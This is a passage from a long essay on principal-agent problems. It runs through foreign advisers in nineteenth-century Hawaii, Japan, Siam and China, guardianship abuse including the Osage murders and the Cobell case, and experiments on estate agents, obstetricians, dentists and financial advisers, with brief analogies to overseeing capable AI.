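Hawaii's kings chose their foreign officials much more freely. In the 1840s Kamehameha III had to deal with the British, French and American governments and needed people who understood their laws. Newbury (2001), in *Patronage and Bureaucracy in the Hawaiian Kingdom, 1840–1893*, counts about fourteen foreign officials in 1844 and perhaps forty-eight by 1851, including judges, customs officers and sheriffs. John Ricord, the only lawyer in the islands, became attorney general almost as soon as he arrived. Gerrit Judd took over the finances, cleared most of a $60,000 debt and had nearly balanced the budget by 1845.

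Historians disagree about who was in charge. James Blount, an American envoy who investigated the kingdom's fall, thought that men like Judd had largely controlled the kings before 1876. *Mr. Blount to Mr. Gresham* also quotes the constitution of 1852, which let the king dismiss ministers at his pleasure. Newbury concludes that the king ruled, with the advisers as his managers. Judd reported to the king, not to the legislature, and could lose his job at any time. Kalākaua, who came to the throne in 1874, appointed about thirty-seven ministers, eleven of them Hawaiian or part-Hawaiian. Newbury worked from the government's own letters about appointments and seems the better guide.

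The Hawaiian kings lost control mainly because of sugar. A treaty let Hawaiian sugar into the United States duty-free, and exports rose from 26 million pounds in 1876 to 213 million in 1887, by Blount's figures. White planters grew rich from this trade, and they had allies in the Honolulu Rifles, a militia that National Geographic's *Jul 6, 1887 CE* describes as largely white settlers. On 6 July 1887, surrounded by the militia, Kalākaua signed a constitution that a small committee had written in haste.

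The Hawaii Supreme Court noted in 1891 that, under the new constitution, the king could remove his cabinet only after the legislature passed a vote of no confidence. Foreigners could also swear loyalty to the constitution without giving up their old citizenship. The American secretary of state confirmed in *Mr. Bayard to Mr. Merrill* that Americans who took the oath were still Americans and that US consuls should treat them that way. Only three years earlier, Hawaii's judges had held in *Aliens & Denizens* that most foreign-born officials had to be naturalized before they could hold a paid post.

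The monarchy therefore lost the power to dismiss its ministers more than five years before it was overthrown. In January 1893 the legislature voted out a cabinet that the planters' party liked, and Queen Liliuokalani tried to introduce a new constitution. American sailors and marines landed on 16 January and took up positions near the palace. The next day a committee of planters, financiers and missionaries' descendants deposed the queen. Blount blamed the revolution more on the cabinet's fall than on her proposed constitution, in a passage that the University of Hawaii at Manoa Library reproduces.

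In *Public Law 103-150* (1993), an apology for the overthrow, the US Congress judged that the revolt would have failed without American support. In 1894, a Senate committee had taken a much kinder view of the American minister. But the new government's president, Sanford Dole, told Blount that it couldn't have kept order by itself during its first several weeks, which supports the 1993 judgment. The United States annexed Hawaii in 1898 and received 1.8 million acres of crown, government and public land, for which the Hawaiians got nothing.

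Judd and his colleagues never tried to take the throne, so it would be misleading to call the revolts of 1887 and 1893 a betrayal by hired advisers. Lorrin Thurston, who helped lead both revolts, was interior minister between them, but he owed that job to the first revolt and had been born in Honolulu. The civil servants played little part. Newbury found that the interior department kept collecting taxes and issuing licenses through the revolution almost without a pause, much as Bismarck's officials had carried on without him.

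### Japan

Japan's government hired thousands of foreigners after 1868 and planned from the start to do without them. Borriello's *The oyatoi gaikokujin (御雇い外国人) and the Modernization of the Educational System* describes a policy under which Japanese officials kept control and management, Japan paid the whole cost, and the government replaced the foreigners as soon as it could. The number in government service peaked at a little over 500 in the mid-1870s and fell to about 150 ten years later.

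Japan's foreign advisers were expensive. Thomas Kinder, the British director of the mint in Osaka, earned 1,045 yen a month, while the head of the government earned 800. Some of that pay was probably agency rent, but Japan could end it by letting a contract run out, as it did with Kinder's in 1875. The government also put its own people above or beside the foreigners. According to *Meiji Modernizers*, Inoue Masaru, who had studied in London, took charge of the mint and the mines in 1869 because he seemed likely to work well with the foreign advisers there.

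Training replacements for the foreigners also had agency problems. *Educational systems for the training of scientists and engineers in Meiji Japan* reports that grants for students abroad took about 18 percent of the education ministry's budget in 1873. Some students didn't study much, and others switched from practical subjects to ones the government had less use for. The government replaced the grants with loans that year. *Western "Money Doctors"* (2022) explains that universities at home eventually made the costly foreigners unnecessary.

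Japan's agency loss was therefore modest, and its gain very large. It kept its position throughout and became a colonial power itself. But other countries couldn't easily copy this. Uemura (2008), in *Salaries of Oyatoi (Japan's Foreign Employees) in Early Meiji*, calls the successful transfer of modern industry to such a distant and different country extremely rare for its time.

### Siam

King Chulalongkorn of Siam, now Thailand, thought his country's worst shortage was of trained people. He wrote that employing foreigners "is like having ready-made textbooks". Siam lay between British and French territory. In 1907 it employed 126 Britons, 36 Germans, 12 Italians and only 5 French (Numnonda 1974, *The First American Advisers in Thai History*). Britons held many posts in the tax, customs and survey departments.

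Chulalongkorn reserved the top post, general adviser, for people from less threatening countries. The adviser dealt with foreign policy, law, finance and almost anything else. The first, from 1892, was a Belgian lawyer, Gustave Rolin-Jaequemyns. Chulalongkorn later decided that Belgium was too dependent on Britain and France to help, and that an American adviser's government would take more interest in Siam's troubles. In 1902 the diplomat Phya Suriya expected an American to be loyal, partly because the United States had opposed carving up China (Oblas 1972), although it had annexed Hawaii four years earlier.

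Edward Strobel, a Harvard law professor, took the job on a two-year contract at £3,000 a year with a house. Siamese officials had asked the American secretary of state and the crown prince, among others, about his manners. The post carried no formal power. Rolin-Jaequemyns had described it as purely consultative, though Focus on Belgium's *Gustave Rolin-Jaequemyns, the most influential European in Thailand* describes him as controlling reform in every department. The British envoy in Bangkok, Ralph Paget, reported that Strobel was running all of Siam's foreign affairs. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the king kept formal authority and Strobel had much of the real authority.

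Strobel traded Siamese land for legal independence. Siam couldn't try many foreigners, or Asians under foreign protection, in its own courts. In 1907 it gave France three Cambodian provinces in return for some smaller areas and jurisdiction over France's Asian subjects. In 1909 it gave Britain four Malay states. In return, Britain gave up its legal privileges, with some conditions, and lent Siam £4 million for a railway.

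It's hard to say whether a more loyal adviser would have kept the land. Strobel thought the Malay states were more trouble than they were worth, and the king had said much the same in 1891. But many court officials hated the 1909 treaty and resented that Strobel had told them almost nothing about it. After Strobel died, Paget, Britain's negotiator, threatened to go home unless Siam dealt with him through Strobel's assistant, Jens Westengard. A principal should be nervous about an adviser whom the other side insists on, and Paget's praise for both men is poor evidence that they served Siam well.

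The American advisers' dealings with their own country are better evidence of whose interests they served. Westengard spent years pressing Washington to give up American legal privileges in Siam, although the State Department wanted to wait until Siam had finished its new law codes. An adviser working for American interests would probably not have done this.

Siam took the job back gradually. In 1916 it cut the title to adviser in foreign affairs, although the duties stayed much the same. Numnonda's *American Foreign Affairs Advisers in Thailand* describes a wider change from 1915, when the government began moving foreigners from executive posts to advisory ones. It often ignored their advice, and it replaced them as Thais trained abroad became available. Siam had once removed foreigners from power far more violently. In the 1680s a Greek adventurer, Constantine Phaulkon, became King Narai's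 chief minister and helped bring in French troops. He was killed in a palace coup in 1688, and the new king drove the French out.

### The Chinese customs

China put foreigners in charge of assessing its taxes on foreign trade for nearly a century. The arrangement began in 1854, when rebels drove the Chinese tax collectors out of Shanghai and foreign consuls appointed inspectors as a stopgap. Chinese officials found that it worked and later extended it to other ports. Horowitz traces the later history in *The Chinese Maritime Customs Service, 1854–1949*.

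The first inspector general, Horatio Nelson Lay, bought China a fleet of steam gunboats to use against other rebels. When the fleet arrived, the government learned that the British commander had agreed to take orders only from Lay. Lay also demanded more power and threatened to take over the collection of duties. The government dismissed him in 1863 and sent the boats back. Lay's deputy, Robert Hart, replaced him and told his staff to remember that they worked for a Chinese service.

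Hart's staff calculated the duties, but merchants paid them into Chinese banks. This made stealing harder and gave Beijing a firmer hold on customs money than on its other taxes. *Chinese, Imperial Maritime Customs* puts the revenue at 7 million taels of silver in the 1860s and 35 million in the early 1900s. Silver had lost value by then, so in dollars the revenue only doubled, from $11 million to $23 million. The increase was still a great help to a government that could barely collect its other taxes.

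Hart's control of the service also had drawbacks for the government. He decided every promotion himself and favored his relatives. He recruited several nationalities so that the service wouldn't look British, but in forty years he made no serious effort to bring Chinese staff into management. About half of the roughly 22,000 people who ever worked for the service were Chinese, according to China Families' *Search Chinese Maritime Customs Service records*.

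After 1895, China lost wars and borrowed heavily from foreigners against the customs revenue, and its control of the customs service weakened. It promised Britain that the next inspector general would be British. During the revolution of 1911, Hart's successor, Francis Aglen, also took over collecting the revenue and held it to pay foreign creditors. He later said the service was practically independent of the government in finance and ultimately depended on the foreign powers. Its staff had changed little, but their work was now largely to collect debts for foreigners.

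Even so, the Beijing government, which then controlled little of the country, dismissed Aglen in 1927 after he refused to collect a new surtax. The Nationalist government that replaced it chose his eventual successor over Britain's preferred candidate and had him promote more Chinese staff. In 1906, Hart had doubted that any foreigners would still be in the service by 1930 (Kwong 1979), but the last foreign head did not resign until 1950.

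### Which differences mattered

| State | Agents' hold on troops and revenue | Could the ruler dismiss them? | Rival nationalities | Local replacements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengal | Both | Not in practice | No | No | Company rule |
| Company's princely allies | Troops, then often land revenue | Not in practice | Only with Company consent | Local armies shrank | Annexation or British supremacy |
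| Hawaii | Settler militia, then US troops | Until 1887 | Yes | Some | Overthrow and annexation |
| China | Revenue from 1911 | Yes, under foreign pressure | Yes, with a Briton usually in charge | Very late | Independence, but foreign control of customs money |
| Siam | Posts in tax offices | Yes | Yes | Yes | Independence, with loss of land |
| Japan | Neither | Yes | Yes | Yes, early | Independence |

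The cases differ most clearly in whether the foreigners had military backing. Everyone in the table who took over a state had soldiers, either their own or a foreign power's. Control of revenue mattered too, especially in Bengal, where taxes paid for the army that protected the tax collector. In China, having different people assess and collect taxes seems to have worked as a safeguard while it lasted.

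Nearly all of these foreigners had a state behind them, so that backing explains less about the outcomes than one might expect. It mattered more whether the state wanted the country and was able to act. Britons held many posts in Siam's government, but Britain did not annex Siam. In Hawaii, a single American warship was enough to decide the outcome.

Being able to dismiss foreign agents one at a time helped Japan, Siam and China. But it wasn't enough to keep a state safe, because King Kalākaua of Hawaii had the same right until armed men took it away. Having local replacements wasn't enough either, since Hawaii fell despite having many Hawaiian judges and several Hawaiian ministers. Replacement worked in Japan because a Japanese engineer could learn in a few years what a Scottish one knew. A principal who couldn't learn what its agents knew would not have this remedy.

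Egypt's experience is a reason not to rely on hiring foreigners from rival nations, even though the practice looks helpful in the table. In 1878 Egypt's heavily indebted ruler, Ismail, took a Briton and a Frenchman into his cabinet. He dismissed them the next year, and within months their governments had him deposed. Britain occupied the country in 1882. Britain and France were generally rivals, but they agreed that Egypt must pay its debts.

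Geography, rather than the terms of employment, may explain much of the pattern. Britain and France both found Siam useful as a buffer between their empires, and in 1896 they promised each other not to send troops into its central river valley. China was too big for any one power to take over, and the others would have objected. Hawaii was small, lay on the route across the Pacific and had lost most of its native population to disease. Japan's careful terms may also have been a sign of its strength rather than the source of it, since a strong government can impose short contracts and train its own engineers.

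Six cases that differ in all these ways can't show how much each safeguard contributed. They show that a state could hand important work to foreigners from stronger powers and remain independent. But like the lists of deposed kings, they don't provide a base rate. A fairer test would take every state outside Europe in, say, 1850, record which functions foreigners ran and who commanded the nearest troops, and compare what happened to states of similar size and location.

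## Guardians and trustees of people who could not check them

Siam's foreign advisers were ahead of their employers mainly in training. The gap in ability is far wider between a parent and a toddler, or between a guardian and someone with advanced dementia. Toddlers and people with advanced dementia seldom choose their agents, usually can't tell whether they are being served well, and can't force their agents to do better. Yet many of them are not ruined, so a wide gap in ability is not enough on its own to ruin a principal.

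### What the law asks of guardians

In a trust, an owner gives property to a trustee, who must manage it for someone else, often a child. A guardian, usually appointed by a judge, manages another person's money, daily life or both. That person is called the ward. Many American states call a guardian who handles only money a conservator. Trustees and guardians are both fiduciaries, which means the law requires them to be loyal to the person they act for and to take reasonable care.

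The duty of loyalty is very strict. In Keech v Sandford, an English case of 1726, a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. When the lease ran out, the landlord refused to renew it for a child, so the trustee took it himself. The agency loss was apparently zero, because even a perfectly loyal trustee couldn't have renewed the lease for the child. The court made him hand over the lease and the profits anyway. It feared that if trustees could profit from a refusal, few of them would manage to get a lease renewed for a child. The strict rule lets a court judge by who ended up with the lease, since it can't see how hard the trustee tried to persuade the landlord.

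An adult normally gets a guardian only after a judge finds them incapable. In Florida, the court must first appoint a lawyer for the person and send a committee of three to examine them, according to *Florida Professional Guardianship Information* (2025), a report from OPPAGA, the state legislature's research office. *Guardianships* (2010), a report from the US Government Accountability Office, explains that a person under guardianship typically loses basic rights, such as the right to vote, marry or sign a contract.

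Since wards can't check their guardians, the law has other people do it. Guardians usually have to list the ward's property at the start, send the court regular accounts and get permission for major decisions such as selling a house. A judge can dismiss a guardian, and relatives or heirs can sue one. Children can often sue after they grow up, because the time limit for a claim generally doesn't start until then.

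Guardians may also have to buy a bond, under which an insurer repays the ward for a theft and then pursues the thief, who seldom has the money. When a secretary embezzled from two elderly wards of a Washington lawyer, bonding companies paid about $70,000 of the $97,000 the court ordered. By contrast, a Colorado accountant who stole $2 million from a 101-year-old woman had personally repaid only $4,366 by June 2010. But bonds can be far too small. Florida requires professional guardians to have a bond of at least $50,000 covering their whole practice. One guardian there had 275 wards, so the minimum bond would come to about $180 per ward.

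### How often guardians steal

In 2010 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) tried to find out whether abuse by guardians was widespread. It collected hundreds of allegations, then chose 20 closed cases in which a court or regulator had found the guardian guilty or liable. Those guardians had improperly taken $5.4 million from 158 people. One, a taxi driver with a conviction for armed robbery, bought a Hummer with his ward's savings and kept the old man in a filthy basement. Courts had failed to screen the guardian properly in 6 of the 20 cases and to supervise the guardian in 12. GAO investigators also applied for certification as guardians in four states with light checks, using two false identities, one with a dead person's Social Security number. They met the requirements in all four states.

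GAO picked out bad cases, so those cases can't show how common abuse is. GAO's *Elder Abuse* (2016) reported that the national extent of abuse by guardians was still unknown, because courts in the six states it consulted had no reliable figures. At least 1.3 million Americans are under guardianship or something similar, according to the U.S. Senate's *Guardianship Bill of Rights Act of 2026* (2026). But the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, found that most courts can't say how many adults have guardians or who those guardians are.

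Social Security provides something closer to a national rate. When people can't manage their benefits, the government pays the money to a "representative payee", who must spend it on them. The agency's figures implied that fewer than 0.01 percent of payees misused the money. The National Academies' *Most Social Security 'Representative Payees' Perform Duties Well, But Changes Needed* (2007) describes a study that surveyed payees and beneficiaries, then closely examined a small group of payees with warning signs, such as a felony conviction or frequent changes of address. The study estimated that auditing all payees with such signs would expose about 7,000 misusers, bringing the total rate to about 0.2 percent. That is at least twenty times the rate implied by the agency's figures, and it still leaves out undetected theft by payees with no warning signs.

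Almost 95 percent of the beneficiaries in the survey were satisfied with their payees. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because many beneficiaries might not have known if money was missing. The eight-year-old heir in Cotra's story would also rate his sycophants highly.

Minnesota has better evidence about larger sums. Since 2012, state auditors have checked new conservators' first annual accounts against bank statements and receipts if the ward has more than $3,000. Boyko's *Written Testimony to the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging* gives results for January to October 2016. The auditors found nothing wrong in 17 percent of the accounts they checked, minor errors in 48 percent, and worse bookkeeping but no sign of loss in 23 percent. They suspected loss or misuse in the other 12 percent.

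Some of those suspicions had innocent explanations. The National Center for State Courts' *Examples of Conservator Exploitation* followed up 139 suspicious accounts audited between 2012 and 2015. Exploitation was documented in 31 of them, for example by a judge's order to repay the ward. Together, the two figures suggest that about 3 percent of audited accounts involved documented exploitation. The true share may well be higher, because in 22 of the other 108 cases the ward died before or soon after the hearing, and in 11 the court never scheduled a hearing although the ward was alive.

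Even 3 percent is more than ten times the rate for Social Security payees. Minnesota's auditors looked harder, but its conservators also had more to steal. They managed roughly $160,000 per ward, while a payee handles around $10,600 a year per beneficiary.

None of these figures fully covers money that guardians take with a court's approval. *Broken trust* (Kornicki, 2026) summarizes CalMatters reporting on a California conservator who hired her husband as her clients' lawyer and hired his company to provide their home care. The couple earned roughly $3 million from six of these cases between 2019 and 2025. When clients could no longer afford the care, the conservator moved them somewhere cheaper and sold their homes, with the court's approval. Some of the money paid for real care, so the agency loss was presumably well under $3 million, but a count of thefts could miss it entirely.

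### Parents and other relatives

The law mostly leaves parents alone. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security Administration Representative Payees* (2025), family members serve over 85 percent of the Social Security beneficiaries who have a payee to manage their benefits, and parents with custody of a child don't have to file annual accounts. American child protection agencies confirm abuse or neglect of more than 7 children in 1,000 each year, mostly by parents. They miss many cases, and the share over a whole childhood is much higher, perhaps one in eight. But a small child left to decide alone would probably not survive, so even rather bad parents leave a child much better off.

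Affection probably explains most of this, since parents usually look after their children when nobody is watching. Affection is also why the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton offers a mother and baby as a model for AI. Self-interest and reputation help too, because parents share a home with the child, neighbors and teachers may notice neglect, and a child who does well may one day look after the parents.

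Kinship is a less reliable safeguard for adults with money. In *Selected Characteristics and Self-Perceived Performance* (2009), 94 percent of all payees reported that their beneficiary had never gone without necessities such as food, housing or medicine, compared with 89 percent of payees who weren't relatives. But payees were rating their own performance, and non-relatives may take on harder cases. In Minnesota's documented cases of exploitation, the culprits were most often the victims' children. But about two thirds of the state's conservators were relatives, according to a newspaper story republished by the campaign group NASGA (2016), so this doesn't show that relatives steal more than professionals do.

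The press gives a different impression. Of the 26 culprits in cases that the National Center for State Courts found in news reports from 2015 and 2016, 18 were not relatives. A professional can rob dozens of people, which makes a bigger story. But family cases also reach the courts. In August 2026 a jury found a Maryland woman guilty of exploiting her grandmother, for whom she was guardian. She and her father had taken more than $120,000, and she spent money on jewelry, designer shoes and football tickets (D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *Maryland Woman Found Guilty of Financial Exploitation of an Elderly Incapacitated Victim* (2026)).

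Parents can also take a child's money. Jackie Coogan became a star at six in Charlie Chaplin's *The Kid* and earned an estimated $3 million to $4 million as a child. When he turned 21 in 1935, his mother and the family's business manager, whom she later married, refused to give him the money. California law treated a child's earnings as the parents' property. Coogan sued in 1938 and got about $126,000, roughly half of what was left.

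California's Coogan Act of 1939 let judges who approved a child's contract order that part of the pay be put in a trust, but many contracts never went before a judge. Since 2000 the earnings have belonged to the child, and employers must pay 15 percent directly into an account that the parents can't withdraw from. The Chinese customs service had a similar safeguard as long as its foreign staff did not hold the customs duties. In 2025 California extended similar protection to children in online videos. But the parent often has to set that money aside, so the child again depends on the parent's honesty.

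### The Osage guardianships

Unlike most of these wards, the Osage people of Oklahoma generally did not need help. When Congress divided their land among individuals in 1906, Chief James Bigheart insisted that the tribe keep its mineral rights in common, as the Osage Nation's *Reign of Terror* recounts. Each member on the tribal roll got a "headright", a share of the income from oil and other minerals. The oil boom then made the Osage some of the richest people in the world.

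In 1921 Congress required courts to appoint guardians for people of at least half Osage ancestry until they proved their "competency". Children with less Osage ancestry also had to have guardians, even if their parents were alive, according to Osage Culture. Marketplace's *How government-mandated “guardianship” enabled the Osage murders* (2023) describes the guardians as non-Native lawyers, businessmen, politicians and ranchers who could veto a purchase as small as a tube of toothpaste. One guardian compared an Osage adult to "a child six or eight years old".

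Many guardians robbed their wards. One bought a car for $250 and resold it to his ward for $1,250. In 1924 the Indian Rights Association, a campaigning group, estimated that guardians had stolen at least $8 million directly from their wards' accounts (cited by Schilling, History.com).

Some outsiders killed for headrights, which they couldn't buy but could inherit. In the early 1920s, at least two dozen Osage people were murdered or died suspiciously. Ernest Burkhart took part in a plot that killed several relatives of his Osage wife, Mollie. A register in the National Archives lists him as the guardian of their two children.

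The guardians' greater ability explains little of this. The law had taken away the wards' power to refuse, and the county judges who should have protected them often handed out guardianships as rewards to political supporters. Swindlers would have targeted the wards anyway, but most adults could probably have done better managing their own money. This is one of the clearer cases in which delegation was worse than deciding alone, and the wards had not chosen to delegate.

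A few wards fought back. Myron Bangs Jr. paid for a private audit of his accounts and sent the results to the government, a BNN Bloomberg reporter found. In 1925 Congress barred people without Osage ancestry from inheriting headrights from anyone who was at least half Osage.

### A trustee that couldn't produce its accounts

The federal government was a trustee for hundreds of thousands of Native Americans. From 1887 it divided many reservations into individual plots and held the land in trust. It leased much of the land to ranchers, loggers and oil companies, and was supposed to pass the income to the owners. Elouise Cobell, a member of the Blackfeet Nation who had helped found a bank, spent years asking officials what had happened to the money. In 1996 she and other account holders sued the government.

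The government couldn't produce full accounts. Many records were missing, and during the case Treasury staff destroyed 162 boxes of documents that might have been relevant. A judge ruled in 1999 that the government had breached its duties as trustee. The amount it owed was much harder to establish. Cobell's side put it at about $47 billion. In 2008 another judge awarded $455.6 million, but an appeals court threw out that award. The two sides settled in 2009 for $3.4 billion, more than half of it to buy plots whose ownership had become split among many heirs.

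Cobell could read accounts as well as the officials could, but she was at a disadvantage because the trustee kept the records, and kept them badly. It took her thirteen years to get a settlement, and nobody ever established the true agency loss. The account holders also couldn't move their land to another trustee, even after the settlement.

### Who was watching

Guardians who had a capable outsider watching them are hard to compare with guardians who didn't, because theft that nobody notices is never recorded. Some of GAO's cases came to light only by luck. A Kansas social worker and his wife abused mentally ill adults in their group home for almost two decades, until children on a school bus saw residents working naked on the couple's farm. The husband was one woman's guardian, landlord and therapist, and he also received her benefits, so nobody else routinely saw what he did with her money.

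The people responsible for overseeing guardians and trustees were sometimes unable to do so. When a Colorado conservator failed to report his fees for three years, the court's examiners told the victim's family that they had neither the time nor the knowledge to deal with the case.

When competent outsiders checked guardians' accounts, they could often recognize misuse easily. Minnesota's auditors found payments to nail salons from the account of an elderly man with a brain injury, and a pickup truck bought for a nursing home resident who had no driver's license. An audit took eight hours on average. A ward with dementia couldn't do that work, but a trained bookkeeper could, because auditors are about as capable as the guardians they check. The eight-year-old in Cotra's analogy has no adult who can do this checking.

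An outsider may also see a problem but have no power to stop it. In 2013 April Parks, a professional guardian in Las Vegas, moved a retired couple out of their home under a court order they hadn't known about. Their daughter complained for years with little success. A grand jury later indicted Parks on over 200 counts. She pleaded guilty to exploitation and theft, and in 2019 a judge sentenced her to at least 16 years in prison. According to the National Center for State Courts, relatives who sue have to spend their own money, while the guardian can use the ward's money to fight them.

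Official overseers have more power, but they don't always use it. Stephan Grisham, who ran a guardianship firm in Minnesota, confessed to stealing $120,000 from his wards over two years, partly to pay for gambling. The federal veterans' department had begun investigating how he spent one veteran's money, and his firm's lawyers and employees turned him in. In Florida, by contrast, the Miami Herald reported that a state audit published in 2025 found the office responsible for professional guardians did no meaningful routine oversight. The office relied on an optional questionnaire that guardians filled in about themselves.

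OPPAGA found that for 35 percent of active professional cases, Florida's new guardianship database had no record of whether guardians had filed their required reports. The state received an estimated 136 complaints against professional guardians in 2024, or about one for every fifty active cases. That rate offers little reassurance because the wards most at risk are the least able to complain.

Texas sends state reviewers into county courts to review guardianship cases. According to Texas Courts' *Guardianship Abuse, Fraud, and Exploitation Deterrence Program Annual Report* for 2025, they found required documents missing in about a third of 4,669 active cases and discovered that 474 wards had died. Most of the reviews were return visits to counties that had done especially badly before. Compliance scores in those counties had risen by 11 percent on average, but part of that rise may be chance,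 because places picked for unusually bad results tend to look better the next time. Missing documents make theft harder to spot, but they don't show that it occurred.

Since the Parks case, Nevada has begun appointing a lawyer for each adult under guardianship. It is also building a system that connects directly to wards' bank accounts, so court staff can see spending without relying on the guardian's report. The state planned to start testing the system in October 2025, but the Permanent Guardianship Commission's *Guardianship Commission Agenda and Meeting Materials* (2026) describes it as still in development.

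Children regain control of their decisions more easily than adults do. Like a boy king, a child under guardianship usually gets control on a date set in advance by law, without having to prove anything to the guardian. Guardianship of an adult often lasts until death, and the findings in the 2026 Senate bill describe restoration of rights as very rare. Many wards never recover, but those who do may struggle to prove it because the guardian often controls the money they would need for a lawyer.

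Senator Tammy Duckworth introduced the Guardianship Bill of Rights Act in March 2026. It would guarantee wards a lawyer, set national standards and make "supported decision-making" the usual alternative to guardianship (Congress.wiki, *Guardianship Bill of Rights Act of 2026*, 2026). People with this support choose helpers who explain their options, but they make the decisions themselves and can change helpers. This could suit someone with mild dementia who still understands the choices, but someone with advanced dementia would need another person to decide.

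## Experiments on experts whose clients cannot judge their work

Researchers who study dentists, estate agents and taxi drivers can often compare what an agent did with what a loyal agent would have done. These agents do much the same job thousands of times for clients who know very different amounts about it, and the researcher sometimes knows the right answer before the agent gives one. A court can sometimes find out what a guardian took, but it can seldom find out what a loyal guardian would have achieved with the same money.

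### Services that buyers can't judge

*The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, sorts goods by when buyers learn what they are getting. Buyers already know what petrol is, look at clothes before buying them, and learn about a wine by drinking it. With some services, the buyer can't judge the quality or the need for the work even afterward. The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni named these "credence goods" in 1973, because the buyer has to take the seller's word. After a brake repair, for example, the driver may find that the car stops well but still not know whether the old discs needed replacing.

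A seller who diagnoses a problem and also sells the fix can cheat in several ways. A dentist can fill a healthy tooth (overtreatment), a mechanic can do a cheap repair that doesn't fix the fault (undertreatment), and either can bill for work they never did (overcharging). Clients often notice undertreatment because the fault comes back. Overtreatment is safer for the seller because a healthy tooth still feels fine after an unnecessary filling.

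Experiments on experts whose clients cannot judge their work give the best measurements of how a better-informed agent with different interests behaves. Researchers can keep the job the same and change only what the client seems to know or what the expert stands to gain. They can also count the honest transactions, whereas a list of deposed kings includes only the cases where delegation failed.

### Experts as their own clients

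Experts sometimes do the same job for themselves that they do for clients, and the difference in results is a rough measure of agency loss. In *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (2008), the economists Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson studied nearly 100,000 home sales around Chicago, including about 3,300 in which an estate agent owned the home.

A real estate agent in the study typically kept about 1.5 percent of the sale price after sharing the commission with others. If waiting for a better offer would add $10,000 to the price, the client would gain more than $9,000 and the agent only $150, perhaps for several more weekends of showing the house. The agent therefore has a reason to recommend the first decent offer. When agents sold their own homes, they waited 9.5 days longer on average and got 3.7 percent more than when they sold clients' homes, after adjusting for many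 differences between the homes.

On a $200,000 house, 3.7 percent is $7,400, of which the agent would have received $111. An agent avoiding a little work could therefore cost the client thousands of dollars, so the agency loss can be large even when the agency rent is small.

The gap was wider where an agent's knowledge mattered more, such as on streets where the houses were so different that owners could learn little from their neighbors' sales. Agents may own nicer homes in ways the data don't record, or be in less of a hurry to move, but nicer homes wouldn't explain this pattern.

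*Physicians Treating Physicians* (Johnson and Rehavi, 2016) makes a similar comparison between mothers who are doctors and mothers who are not. It covers 582,528 first births in California to mothers aged 24 or over, in families where at least one parent had a college degree. Of these mothers, 3,286 were doctors. American obstetricians usually earn a few hundred dollars more for a cesarean than for a vaginal birth, although the operation takes less time on average. A woman in labor can hardly get a second opinion, but one who is a doctor may know enough to do without it.

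In most hospitals, mothers who were doctors had a cesarean rate 2.1 percentage points (7 percent) lower than that of comparable mothers. The whole gap came from cesareans performed after the mother had tried to give birth naturally, when the guidelines are often vague. Doctors were just as likely as other mothers to have a planned cesarean, so they weren't simply avoiding surgery. In Texas, where the records include the mother's specialty, doctors whose work was relevant to childbirth had a rate about 4 percentage points below that of other mothers, while the rate for doctors in other fields barely differed from the public's.

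Johnson and Rehavi also looked at hospitals owned by an HMO, a type of insurer that provides care as well as paying for it. Most doctors there earn a salary and the hospital bears the cost of surgery, so a cesarean loses the hospital money. The cesarean rate for ordinary mothers was almost 5 percentage points lower in these hospitals than elsewhere, but the rate for mothers who were doctors was about the same in both. Ordinary mothers probably had too many cesareans where surgery was profitable. They may have had too few in the HMO's hospitals, since they had more hemorrhages there than mothers did elsewhere.

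If the care doctors receive when they give birth shows roughly what a loyal obstetrician would do, the agency loss outside the HMO's hospitals was about two unnecessary cesareans per 100 births. Johnson and Rehavi also found more infections there among mothers who weren't doctors than among those who were, so the loss was medical as well as financial. But nearly all the cesareans would have happened even with a loyal obstetrician.

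### Undercover patients and investors

A researcher can also send an expert a client whose needs are already known. Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, sent one man to 180 dentists in and around Zurich. He had slight decay in the enamel of a tooth. Under Swiss guidelines such decay should not be filled, and four dentists who advised the researchers agreed. He showed every dentist the same X-ray and asked for an examination, a recommendation and a price.

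Fifty dentists, or 28 percent, recommended at least one filling. Their estimates averaged 535 Swiss francs (about $550). If the man had accepted all this advice, he would have wasted about 149 francs per visit on average, more than the average examination fee of 93 francs. He might also have damaged his teeth, because a filling can make later decay more likely.

Dentists with time to spare were more likely to recommend a filling. Those who recommended one could offer an appointment within about six working days on average, compared with ten for those who didn't. Gottschalk and colleagues found no effect from the number of other dentists nearby. Dentists who displayed their price level were about 16 percentage points less likely to recommend a filling. The law requires this display, but most dentists didn't comply. Those who follow this rule may also follow others, and the display itself probably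 doesn't make them more honest.

Financial advisers did badly in a similar test. For *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent people trained to pose as clients on nearly 300 visits to Boston-area advisers. Some brought portfolios with a mistake that was profitable for advisers, such as chasing whatever had recently gone up. Others already owned cheap, well-diversified index funds, which follow the market.

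When a client's mistake was profitable for the advisers, they generally failed to correct it and often reinforced it. They also urged clients with good portfolios to switch to actively managed funds, which charge higher fees. They recommended active funds in about half of the visits and encouraged index funds in fewer than one in ten. Washington Monthly's *think twice about that financial advisor* (2012) describes the adviser's predicament: if the right advice is simple and free, any complicated advice an adviser can sell is likely to be overpriced and somewhat wrong.

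### Honest mistakes

Some financial advisers believe their own bad advice. In *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (2021), Juhani Linnainmaa, Brian Melzer and Alessandro Previtero compared the personal accounts of roughly 4,000 Canadian advisers with those of their clients. Like their clients, the advisers traded too often, chased past returns and bought expensive active funds. After fees, both groups trailed the benchmark by about 3 percent a year. The advisers kept investing the same way after leaving the industry, so they weren't holding these funds just to impress clients.

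That part of the clients' loss came from the advisers' lack of ability and was not agency loss, because a loyal adviser with the same mistaken beliefs would have given the same advice. Banning commissions might not help those clients much, but better-informed advisers would.

Conflicts of interest can matter in finance even when people honestly believe in the funds they sell, because incentives can shape those beliefs. People who earn their living selling active funds have a reason to believe in them, and firms that sell such funds may prefer to hire people who already do.

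The dentists may also have made mistakes. They recommended one to six fillings each, in thirteen different teeth between them, which looks like confusion as well as greed. Gottschalk and colleagues can't rule out diagnostic error. But the dentists recommended fillings more often when the man was dressed as a poorer patient, and error alone shouldn't produce that difference.

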